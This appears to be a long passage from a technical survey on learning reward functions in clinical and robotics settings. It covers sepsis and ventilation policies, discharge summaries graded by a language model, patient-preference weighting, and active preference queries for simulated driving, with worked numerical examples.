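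The reward also depends on when survival is measured. Xu, Habib and colleagues counted deaths only up to discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy penalized for a death 60 days later might wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. But with their cut-off, a patient who leaves intensive care and then dies on the ward counts as a success.

To compare rewards, they kept the patients and the learning algorithm the same and changed only the reward:

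| Reward used in training | Same choice as the doctors, among survivors | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | 25.4% | −45.3 |
| Changes in an organ failure score | 27.5% | −13.1 |
| A combination of outcome and intermediate rewards | 27.5% | −17.7 |
| None (the doctors' own treatment) | | −54.5 |

A reward based only on survival gives no feedback until the outcome is known, and a robust patient may survive poor treatment while a very ill one dies despite good treatment. Intermediate rewards help with this, but a policy that earns a point whenever blood pressure is in a certain range can collect points by giving more vasopressors, whether or not the patient is recovering. Xu, Habib and colleagues found that policies trained on the hand-written rewards tended to recommend higher doses than one whose reward subtracted points for treatment.

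The scores in the last column are harder to interpret. They are importance-sampling estimates of another reward, which the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote. By this measure, the doctors did worse than every policy. Either they treated sepsis very badly or the score leaves out much of what they were trying to achieve, and we can't tell which from these estimates.

### Inferring doctors' priorities from their actions

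Inverse reinforcement learning can use the doctors' decisions as demonstrations, but it has to assume that doctors usually choose well. A common version of this assumption is

P(a) = exp(α Q(a)) / Σ exp(α Q(b))

where P(a) is the probability that a doctor chooses treatment a, Q(a) is the return from choosing it and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available treatments b. The number α describes how reliably doctors pick the better treatment. If two treatments differ in return by 1, a doctor picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 1 and 52% of the time when α is 0.1.

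This model allows for random mistakes but not shared ones. If a hospital's protocol gives nearly everyone too much fluid, the algorithm will infer that fluid is valuable. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that the assumption of near-optimal treatment is often false, because doctors' expertise, hospitals' protocols and patients themselves all vary.

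Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied the method to doctors' decisions about when to take patients off ventilators and how deeply to sedate them. The researchers wrote a reward with seven parts, covering factors such as stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, and an algorithm inferred the weight of each part from 566 hospital admissions. On 141 further admissions, the resulting policy matched the doctors' choices 53.9% of the time.

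Yu and colleagues inferred weights ranging from 0.02 to 0.28 and concluded that doctors give priority to keeping vital signs in the normal range and limiting time on the ventilator. The records give this conclusion little support, because seven equal weights predicted the doctors' decisions about as well as the inferred ones. A policy trained with the equal weights agreed with the doctors 53.5% of the time. It is also unclear whether more ventilator time raises or lowers the reward, since the printed formula adds points for each further step on the ventilator but the text describes these steps as a penalty. The weights do matter somewhat, because policies trained with three randomly chosen sets agreed with the doctors only 14% to 24% of the time.

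The inferred policy also matched expert treatment less closely than other treatment. It agreed with the doctors' sedation choices 44.5% of the time for patients who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt, whose treatment the researchers classed as expert, and 63.4% of the time for patients who needed a breathing tube more than once.

*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) presents a statistical method that similarly assumes clinicians try to do what is best for each patient by that patient's own standards. In bipolar disorder, for example, an antidepressant may relieve depression but bring on mania. If doctors tend to avoid the drug for certain patients, the method infers that those patients mind mania more. The same decisions could reflect the doctors' own caution. In its basic form, the method handles one decision between two treatments with two outcomes.

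### Turning discharge summaries into comparisons

Doctors also describe in writing how treatment went. Tan and colleagues turned these descriptions into comparisons, because asking doctors to compare thousands of trajectories would be expensive. *Construction de récompenses par apprentissage par préférences*, by Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, had proposed fitting rewards to a physician's comparisons of patient histories, but the application it outlined used the simulated cancer patients and a programmed rule.

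The sepsis study covered 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of which 3,877 ended in death. The records ran from 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps, with 48 variables describing the patient's state. The procedure was:

1. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, read each discharge summary and graded the patient's course from 1 to 5. It also gave a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment.
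2. A program paired patients with different grades and recorded a preference for the one with the higher grade.
3. A neural network fitted a reward for each state and treatment, using a modified Bradley–Terry model.
4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm learned a policy from that reward.

The grades had these meanings:

| Grade | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
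| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting complications or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

For a patient i with a higher grade than patient j, the fitting procedure minimizes

loss = w × log(1 + exp(m − (R(i) − R(j))))

w = Δ × ηᵢ × ηⱼ

m = m₀ + kΔ

Here Δ is the difference in grade and each η is a relevance score. The *weight* w makes a pair count more if the grades are far apart and both summaries are informative. The *margin* m keeps the loss high until the returns differ by a clear amount, which grows with the difference in grade. The designers choose m₀ and k.

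Suppose the two summaries have relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8, m₀ is 0 and k is 0.5. If the grades are 5 and 2, the weight is 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 and the margin is 1.5. If the grades are 5 and 4, the weight is 0.72 and the margin is 0.5. When the returns currently differ by 1, the losses are

grades 5 and 2: 2.16 × log(1 + exp(0.5)) = 2.10

grades 5 and 4: 0.72 × log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.34

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.31 in both cases, whereas the modified version puts far more weight on separating the good recovery from the death.

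Nobody had to assign a number to death, but the constants still affect how much death counts, as they did with regularization. The formula also treats every step between grades as equally large, so moving from grade 2 to grade 3, the difference between dying and surviving, adds as much to the margin as moving from partial to good recovery.

### Do the grades reflect doctors' judgement?

Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries with the same instructions. On average, two clinicians gave the same grade 73.6% of the time, and the model agreed with a clinician 72.2% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were by one grade. A measure that counts large disagreements more heavily is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On this measure, the clinicians scored 0.917 with one another and 0.910 with the model. They agreed less about relevance, scoring 0.684 with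 one another and 0.661 with the model.

The model applied the instructions about as consistently as the clinicians did. Part of the task was easy, because a reader who can tell whether the patient died can narrow the five grades to two or three. The clinicians were also on the research team, and nobody asked them to compare patients without the grading instructions.

Those instructions rank outcomes in writing, much like the dermatologists' reward tables for skin cancer but with fewer exact values. They place any survival above any death, and a patient discharged to a hospice normally gets a 3. They also place a slow death above a sudden one, though some families would prefer the opposite. A death after metastatic cancer or frailty is more likely to get a 2 than a 1, so the grade partly reflects how ill the patient was before treatment.

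Hindsight may also bias the summaries, because the doctors who wrote them already knew how the patients had fared. A doctor may have described the same early decisions more favourably after a recovery than after a death.

### What the fitted reward predicts

Tan and colleagues added up each patient's fitted rewards and checked whether higher totals went with better outcomes. They did the same for three hand-written rewards. One used only survival, one combined survival with organ failure and lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), and one used an early warning score based on vital signs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. Good rewards should have positive correlations in the first and last columns and negative correlations elsewhere.

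| Reward | Days without organ support | Time until shock resolved | Death | Fluids given | Vasopressors given | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Same, without relevance scores | 0.44 | −0.19 | −0.55 | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Organ failure and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
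| Early warning score | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Fitted to shuffled grades | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The reward fitted to summaries had the strongest correlation with every measure except death. As expected, the survival reward correlated more strongly with death, because it is calculated from patient deaths.

Some of the fitted reward's other advantages also come from how it was made. The discharge score ranks where patients went, from home at the top to a hospice or death at the bottom, and the model was instructed to consider the same information when grading. The fitted reward takes the doses of fluids and vasopressors as inputs, so it could correlate with them by subtracting points for treatment. The time until shock resolved is a fairer test. The fitted reward correlated weakly with it, though more strongly than the other rewards did.

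The test with shuffled grades shows that the ordering of patients matters, but not that the summaries add anything beyond who lived and who died. To test that, Tan and colleagues would have needed to fit a reward in the same way to comparisons between survivors and patients who died. This test matters because, in the simulated cancer trials, a reward fitted to survival comparisons already did better than a written reward with the same goal.

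### Testing the sepsis policy on records

The researchers next checked whether patients did better when their doctors' doses happened to be closer to those the learned policy recommends. They measured the average distance between the two and adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity. The table shows how outcomes changed when that distance grew by one standard deviation.

| Policy trained on | Odds of death | Days without organ support in the first week | Hours until shock resolved |
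|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +62% | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival only | +65% | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| Early warning score | +36% | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| Nothing (random doses) | −1% | +0.21 | −4.2 |

Patients whose treatment was close to the summary-based policy had less organ support and spent less time in shock. The summary-based policy was clearly better than the survival policy on these measures, but there was practically no difference in deaths.

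The row for random doses is a reason for caution. A policy with no medical knowledge should show no relationship with recovery, yet shock ended about four hours sooner in patients whose treatment was less like the random policy. This is probably because a random dose is farther on average from no treatment (two levels) than from a medium dose (1.2 levels), and patients who needed little treatment were less ill. The statistical adjustment evidently didn't remove this difference in illness. The difference could make any policy that recommends low doses look good, and the summary-based policy favoured minimal treatment for milder cases. Tan and colleagues state that their results are associations and don't establish what effect the policy would have.

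The researchers repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They applied, without refitting, a version of the reward that used only variables available in both databases. It had correlations of −0.69 with death, 0.74 with days without organ support and −0.36 with time until shock resolved. The survival reward again correlated more strongly with death, at −0.76. They then trained new policies on the Amsterdam records, and the summary-based policy still led on recovery, but by a smaller margin. This is good evidence that the fitted reward isn't specific to one hospital. But the Amsterdam analysis used no graded summaries, and random doses were again significantly associated with the duration of shock.

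### Rewards that a language model designs

Xu, Habib and colleagues gave a language model a different job. Instead of grading patients, it wrote the reward as computer code. The model first chose the most important measurements from a statistical summary of the records, and clinicians checked its choices. It then wrote a formula for a health score Φ, which is higher when measurements are close to normal and recent. The reward for each step is

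reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now) − λ × cost of treatment

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets the importance of avoiding unnecessary treatment. Suppose γ is 1, the health score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the treatment cost comes to 0.1. The reward is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the score falls back to 0.4 in the next hour, the patient's earlier gain of 0.3 disappears. Over a whole stay these changes cancel, as in potential shaping, and leave the final health score minus the first, less the cost of all the treatment. The formula also shrinks the health score as time passes, to discourage long stays.

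The researchers deliberately left death out of the reward, arguing that a training signal should depend only on what doctors could have known at the time of each decision. This is also an objection to grading summaries. In one test, they told a language model how each patient fared and had it divide 15 points (−15 if the patient died) among the decisions that seemed most important. The resulting sepsis policy agreed with doctors least often, at 24.8%. But its estimated score of −17.9 was much better than the −45.3 for the plain survival reward, so hindsight did not make the reward useless.

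The researchers also used outcomes later, to help choose among the many candidate rewards the language model wrote. They checked how well each reward's totals matched survival and organ failure.

For sepsis, the policy trained on the chosen reward had an estimated score of −12.4, 77% better than the doctors' −54.5. These scores use the reward that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so the percentage does not directly measure lives saved. The simple organ failure reward scored −13.1, with an overlapping uncertainty range. The chosen reward compared more favorably with the hand-written ones for ventilator settings, but for kidney dialysis it scored about the same as the survival reward.

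### From questionnaire answers to weights

Rewards fitted to records describe what doctors consider a good result for patients in general, but two patients with the same illness may want different things. For example, after hand surgery, an opioid relieves pain better than other painkillers but carries more risk of side effects and addiction, so a patient with a history of addiction may prefer to put up with some pain.

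Statisticians study such choices as *dynamic treatment regimes*, sets of rules that adapt a patient's treatment at each stage to what has happened so far. Most methods for finding the best regime need a single outcome to maximize. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) note that letting patients set the weights on several outcomes themselves would be convenient but isn't feasible without special training. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, instead estimated the weights from a questionnaire, in work related to antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their method handles a single decision between two treatments, and each question must have two possible answers.

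Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, extended the idea to several stages, more treatments and questions with more than two answers. They assume that each patient has a hidden preference h. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bh)))

where a reflects how readily people agree with the statement and b how strongly the answer depends on the preference. An algorithm estimates a and b from all the patients' answers, then works out which values of h are plausible for each patient. The value of a treatment is

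U = Φ(h) × benefit + (1 − Φ(h)) × freedom from side effects

In this formula, Φ(h) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below h, so it always falls between 0 and 1.

Take a simplified case in which h can only be −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely at first. These give weights on pain relief of 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. A patient answers two questions, one about wanting strong pain relief (a = 0, b = 2) and a more demanding one about accepting drowsiness to get it (a = −1, b = 2). If the answer to both is yes, the probability of those answers is 0.006 for h = −1, 0.13 for h = 0 and 0.64 for h = 1. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 1%, 17% and 82% for the three preferences, and the average weight on pain relief is

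0.01 × 0.16 + 0.17 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.84 ≈ 0.78

Suppose the opioid would give this patient 0.9 for pain relief and 0.4 for freedom from side effects, while the other drug would give 0.6 and 0.8. The recommendation then depends on the answers:

| Answers | Weight on pain relief | Value of opioid | Value of other drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Yes to one | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
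| No to both | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Patients never have to state a weight, but their answers don't fully determine one. Adding the same amount to every patient's h and adjusting the values of a would fit the answers equally well. The answers therefore show which patients care more about pain relief than other patients do, while the method's assumptions set the midpoint of h. The result also depends on the scales used for the outcomes. If the designers measured pain relief from 0 to 10 and side effects from 0 to 1, the same weights would make pain relief ten times as important.

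Preferences can change between stages, and Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy. In a city, the student might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, to avoid drugs that cloud the mind. After moving to the suburbs, the same student might want to drive, and take the drugs to lower the risk of seizures. Zhong and Wang's method uses a new questionnaire at each stage.

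In simulations with 1,000 patients and two treatments, the new method chose the better treatment for 96.6% of patients, compared with 77.3% for the earlier method. The setup suited the new method because the correct rule was a decision tree, the kind of rule it searches for. With two stages and three treatments at each, it found the right pair of treatments for 91.6% of patients when the correct rule was a tree and 81.6% when it wasn't. The simulated patients also answered questions exactly as the formula assumes.

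### Learning from how satisfied patients are

In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) consider ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning unsuitable for clinical trials because each patient experiences only one trajectory and so can't compare two. The study of discharge summaries avoided this problem by comparing different patients, but that approach yields a single reward function for all patients. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't suit randomized trials either, because the treatments were assigned by chance and so reveal nothing about anyone's goals.

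They designed their method with a two-stage trial for chronic low back pain in mind, in which some patients care most about pain and others about being able to move and work. Each patient has hidden weights on the outcomes, which add up to 1. The algorithm can use questionnaires, choices between hypothetical treatments and satisfaction ratings, including those from the end of the study. The final ratings help with the problem of scales. If patients with little pain who still can't work are dissatisfied, that is evidence of how much function matters to them compared with pain.

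The central result is that the expected value of a treatment separates into two parts:

expected value = Σ (expected weight on an outcome × expected result for that outcome)

Researchers can therefore separately estimate what patients want and what treatments do, then combine the two estimates. The algorithm starts with the last decision and works backwards, so each earlier choice takes the best later treatment into account.

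The separation holds only if the recorded history, including the questionnaires, captures every way preferences affect treatment and recovery. Suppose patients who care most about movement also exercise more at home, and the records don't show it. Their faster recovery would then depend on their preference, and the formula would be wrong. In simulations based on the back pain trial, the method did better than averaging the outcomes, maximizing the last satisfaction rating or using earlier preference-based methods.

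An algorithm can also handle competing outcomes without weighting them. In *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes* (Laber and Lizotte, 2013), the algorithm recommends a set of treatments at each decision, and the doctor and patient can choose from it. Like a partial order, this leaves the hardest trade-off to them.

### When patients and doctors disagree

Patients and doctors can have different preferences, and estimating the patient's doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which patients and providers ranked six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients put a low risk of liver damage first, followed by how and how often they would have to take the drug. Providers ranked those last two features at the bottom, a disagreement that averaging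 the answers would hide.

PiPrO makes separate predictions from a patient community's description of a case and from a physician's, then mixes them:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The researchers tested the algorithm on 10,000 simulated cases with a known outcome, such as whether a patient would keep taking a medicine. Simulated community feedback covered every case but was sometimes wrong at random. Physician feedback covered only some cases and was biased towards predicting that patients would take the medicine. The algorithm learned α, which sets the balance between the two sources, from how often its predictions agreed with the feedback. It gave community feedback less weight when that feedback was wrong more often, and more weight when physician feedback was more biased.

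Making α visible lets people dispute how much each side counts. However, the simulation treats disagreement as error about a fact, while patients and providers in the cholesterol experiment disagreed about what mattered. Neither group was wrong, so measuring reliability could not settle whose priorities should count for more. Even for predicting the known outcome, the algorithm often moved α close to 0 or 1, although values between about 0.4 and 0.6 gave the most accurate predictions. It also learned one α for all cases, but a patient's view of daily injections may deserve more weight than their view of a rare drug interaction.

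### What a test on patients would require

None of these teams reports using its policy to treat patients. They evaluated the sepsis and ventilator policies on past records and tested the questionnaire methods and PiPrO in simulation. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with silent deployment, in which the policy makes recommendations during real treatment but doctors don't see them. This would show how often the policy recommends something dangerous or impractical, but not whether following it would improve patients' outcomes.

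To do that, researchers would need to change some patients' treatment. Templin and colleagues propose either assigning recommendations at random or introducing the system at different clinics at different times. They would record patients' and clinicians' preferences, then track symptoms, side effects and the burden of treatment.

A trial of personalized weights can also mislead if researchers score each patient's results with the same questionnaire-based weights used to choose the treatment. An error in those weights would affect both the treatment and the score, so the policy might appear to work when it doesn't. Asking patients afterwards how satisfied they are would give a more independent check, although they couldn't say how they would have felt on the other treatment.

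## Experiments that choose which trajectories to show people

In a laboratory, volunteers can compare two simulated drives that begin in the same situation, and researchers can let an algorithm choose the pair. This helps because people get tired, and many random pairs would only confirm what earlier answers had shown.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed an algorithm that chooses which trajectories of a simulated car to show people. Many later laboratory studies kept its basic design, in which researchers list what might matter about a drive and use people's comparisons to determine how much each item matters.

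### Choosing a question by the volume it removes

The car shared a road with one other car. Sadigh and colleagues described its driving with five features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, direction, and distance from the other car. The return is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + … + w₅Φ₅(τ)

Each Φ is the total of one feature over the trajectory, calculated with a formula that the researchers wrote, and each w is a weight that the algorithm has to learn. The algorithm keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of weights. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which of two trajectories is better, so it considers only combinations whose squares add up to 1 or less. At first they are all equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

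1. The algorithm draws a large sample of weight combinations from the belief.
2. It searches for a traffic situation and two ways of driving through it for which either answer would rule out as much of the belief as possible.
3. The person looks at both trajectories and picks one.
4. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each combination by min(1, exp(R(chosen) − R(rejected))) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

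Before rescaling, a combination keeps its probability if it agrees with the answer. Otherwise, the more strongly it favoured the rejected trajectory, the more probability it loses.

The first section compared two ways of passing a cyclist. Pass A is quick and tight (progress 1.0, clearance 0.2), and pass B is slower and wider (progress 0.6, clearance 0.8). Suppose only three combinations of weights are possible and the person picks B.

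| Weights on progress and clearance | Belief before | R(B) − R(A) | Multiplied by | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 33% | −0.40 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 33% | 0.14 | 1 | 37% |
| 0 and 1 | 33% | 0.60 | 1 | 37% |

The *volume* removed is the share of the belief that disappears before rescaling, here 11%. If the person had picked A, it would have been 19%. The answer isn't available in advance, so the algorithm scores each pair by the smaller figure and looks for the pair with the highest score. A good pair divides the plausible weights roughly in half, and its two trajectories differ enough for either answer to remove much of the belief. If the differences in return were five times as large, the same answer would cut the first combination to about 6%.

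The algorithm plans only one question ahead, but Sadigh and colleagues proved that it needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible plan to remove 95% as much volume. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes that the search in step 2 finds the best pair, which it may not.

In simulations, the learned weights approached the true ones faster than when the algorithm picked traffic situations at random or chose from a ready-made set of questions. The advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the questions were only lists of feature differences, which didn't have to match trajectories a car could drive.

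The researchers then had people use the system. Each person answered ten questions, and the algorithm began with a reference belief instead of treating all weights as equally likely. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate the driving produced by their learned weights, by a slightly altered version and by a heavily altered one. They preferred the first. However, they did not rate the driving from the reference belief, so it is unclear from this study how much the ten answers improved the driving. Most participants also ended up with very similar weights, which the researchers attributed to the limitations of the features and the simulator.

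### Questions that people can answer

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Dividing the range in half could lead to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, and nobody can see that difference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to argue that an algorithm should consider whether the person can answer. Their criterion is *information gain*:

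information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the weights were known)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, H, is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(answer) measures how unsure the algorithm is about what the person will choose. The subtracted term measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the algorithm's belief. The best question is therefore one whose answer the algorithm can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

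Suppose two combinations of weights, X and Y, are equally likely, and there are three possible questions. For each question, the algorithm assigns equal probability to answers A and B, so H(answer) is 1 bit.

| Chance of choosing A under X and Y | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed, Bradley–Terry | Volume removed, 2017 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 50% | 44% |
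| 60% and 40% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits | 50% | 17% |
| 50% and 50% (identical trajectories) | 1 bit | 0 | 50% | 0% |

One answer to the 90/10 question is worth about 18 answers to the 60/40 question. Comparing a trajectory with itself is worth nothing.

If the algorithm measures volume with the Bradley–Terry formula (the two-option case of the softmax model), it can't distinguish these questions. When the two trajectories are identical, each answer has a probability of one half under any weights, so every combination of weights loses half its probability and rescaling restores it. The algorithm counts this as removing 50% of the volume even though the belief has not changed. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical trajectories are always among the best possible questions by this measure. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually failed to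 find the optimum.

The last column suggests that the flaw comes from combining volume removal with the full formula, the combination Bıyık and colleagues compared with information gain. Sadigh and colleagues' simplified update multiplies by 1 when the trajectories are identical, so it removes nothing, and it also ranks the other two questions correctly.

Fifteen people took part in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people took part in a task with a real Fetch robot arm that reached for a target among obstacles. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart when the questions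 were chosen by information gain.

At the end of each simulation, participants saw the best trajectory according to the weights each method had learned, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this test for the arm because finding its best trajectories took too much computation. Before the questions began, participants ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. The ranking probably made both methods look better, because it prompted people to judge trajectories by the features the algorithm used.

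Designers can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If they decide that an answer must provide at least 0.05 bits to justify a person's time, the 90/10 question is worth asking and the 60/40 question isn't. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the algorithm should stop as soon as no question meets the minimum, because further answers can't, on average, make the remaining questions more informative. The minimum is another number that someone has to choose, and for their simulations the researchers tuned it on 100 simulated users.

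Questions that are easy to answer can still show unrealistic driving. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, give an example from the driving task, where a pair of trajectories was chosen for information gain. In the first, the car repeatedly crashes into the other car, and in the second, it leaves the road and reverses. Someone's choice between them shows how they weigh collisions against leaving the road, but it may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. Katz and colleagues instead picked two plausible combinations of weights that differed clearly, and showed the best trajectory for each. They gave up some information in exchange for driving that looked realistic.

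### Starting with a demonstration

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations to form a rough initial belief about the reward function, then used comparisons to refine it.

Suppose an arm's weights are either careful or hurried, with equal probability, and a person's demonstration is three times as likely under the careful weights. The belief in careful weights rises to 75%. The algorithm then shows two trajectories for which someone careful would choose A 90% of the time and someone hurried 10% of the time. If the person chooses B, the belief in careful weights becomes

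0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25%

One clear answer has overturned the demonstration. This is useful if the person moved slowly only because the arm was hard to control, but an accidental choice can also undo a good demonstration. If the person chooses A instead, the belief rises to 96%, and the algorithm can move on to other questions.

In Palan and colleagues' study, fifteen people taught a Fetch arm with seven joints and rated the combined method as better at learning what they wanted than learning from demonstrations alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer treatment, combined demonstrations with questions chosen by information gain. Simulated users made fewer mistakes on these questions than on volume-removal questions, especially early on.

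### Preparing questions in batches

Choosing each question separately can keep people waiting. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that the 2017 method took an average of 79 seconds to produce one driving question, which would mean more than three hours of waiting in a session of 150 questions. Preparing ten questions at once cut the time to about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes in total.

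The ten highest-scoring questions would be a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. The best of Bıyık and Sadigh's methods starts with 500,000 questions, each a random pair of trajectories, and keeps the 200 that score highest individually. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) instead uses determinantal point processes, which are probability models that assign higher probability to more varied sets.

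The drawback of batches is that the algorithm can't use the first answer to choose the second question. In a simplified simulation, the algorithm learned the most per answer when it chose questions one at a time, less when it chose them in batches, and the least when questions were random. The difference in waiting time is also somewhat exaggerated, because the batch methods picked from trajectories sampled in advance while the older method searched from scratch. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, though they expected batches to remain faster either way.

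Ten people aged 18 to 53 each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing a ball towards one of two baskets. For driving, about 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, while tossing took about 100.

As in 2017, most people's driving weights were very similar, but there were two exceptions. One person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The algorithm was also less certain of these two people's weights. A car that followed such answers would drive dangerously, so cars that learn their passengers' preferences still need limits on what they may do.

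People's preferences differed much more in the tossing task. Three people preferred the red basket. Others preferred the green one, and some of them preferred a throw that went far away to one that landed in the red basket, because a long throw at least looked like an attempt at the green one. Some people weren't sure how to judge a ball that landed between the baskets. The method can therefore detect differences between people when the task and features allow for them.

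A car could also prompt its driver for preferences during the drive, when an answer would affect what the car does next. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), when the driver's aggressiveness is unknown, the car prompts the driver to choose between slowing down and overtaking on the right. In simulated driving, this approach needed fewer questions than two alternatives and scored higher. Twenty-two people also tried it and judged, among other things, whether the questions came at important moments. A real driver would have to answer in traffic, without time to watch two recordings.

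### What the list of features leaves out

Comparisons were supposed to spare people from writing a reward, but in these experiments the researchers wrote most of one. Only four or five weights were left to learn, and the feature formulas already contained preferences. In Katz and colleagues' version of the driving task, the speed feature is

−(v − 1)²

where v = 1 is the maximum speed. The larger its weight, the more strongly the car is drawn to full speed. Someone who would rather drive at 80% of that speed has no weight that expresses this. The collision feature is

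−exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²))

where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the cars. It has the same value whether the other car is in front or behind, so no weight can express a wish to be ahead of it.

A missing feature is harder to notice. Suppose the only features are progress and clearance, and someone prefers the tight pass beside an adult cyclist and the wide pass beside a child. The algorithm sees the same numbers in both cases but gets opposite answers. The weights that fit best make the two passes equally good:

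0.4 × weight on progress = 0.6 × weight on clearance

With these weights, each answer has a 50% probability, so asking about this pair again would yield no information gain. The algorithm represents two firm preferences as indifference and won't select the question that could expose the error. Well-chosen questions reduce uncertainty about the weights but can't reveal what is missing from the list.

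One reply is that naming the relevant factors is easier than weighing them. The user studies of reward writing partly support this, but the reply works only if the list of factors is complete.

A formula with the wrong shape is easier to fix than a missing feature. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit many smooth curves. The reward can then peak at a moderate speed if people's answers suggest it should. Researchers still had to design the features by hand, as Katz and colleagues point out.

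### Learning a feature from the answers

Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written features and let a small neural network learn a fifth from each person's answers. The network received the car's sideways position, direction and speed, and its distance from the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen by the algorithm and 75 that were the same for everyone. The researchers trained the network on the first 70 answers, used the next 30 to select the best five of 40 training runs, and reserved the 75 common questions for testing.

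The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. It helped most when the hand-written features had predicted a driver's answers poorly. This suggests that testing how well the reward predicts new comparisons can help show whether the list of hand-written features is incomplete. However, careless answers also make predictions worse, so poor predictions don't prove that a feature is missing.

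With only the hand-written features, the best trajectories for the 15 drivers were almost identical, except that one driver's began by reversing. That driver had chosen many trajectories in which the car went backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied. Katz and colleagues took this as a sign of better personalization, but they didn't ask the drivers whether they liked the results. The network has about 600 adjustable numbers and learned from 70 answers, so some of the variation could be noise, although the better predictions on new questions show that not all of it was.

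The learned feature did not improve predictions for the driver whose answers the hand-written features had predicted best, and this driver's trajectory was the only one of the 15 that was unsafe. A more flexible reward can therefore do harm when the simple one is already adequate. Designers could guard against this by keeping the learned feature only if it improves predictions on comparisons left out of training.

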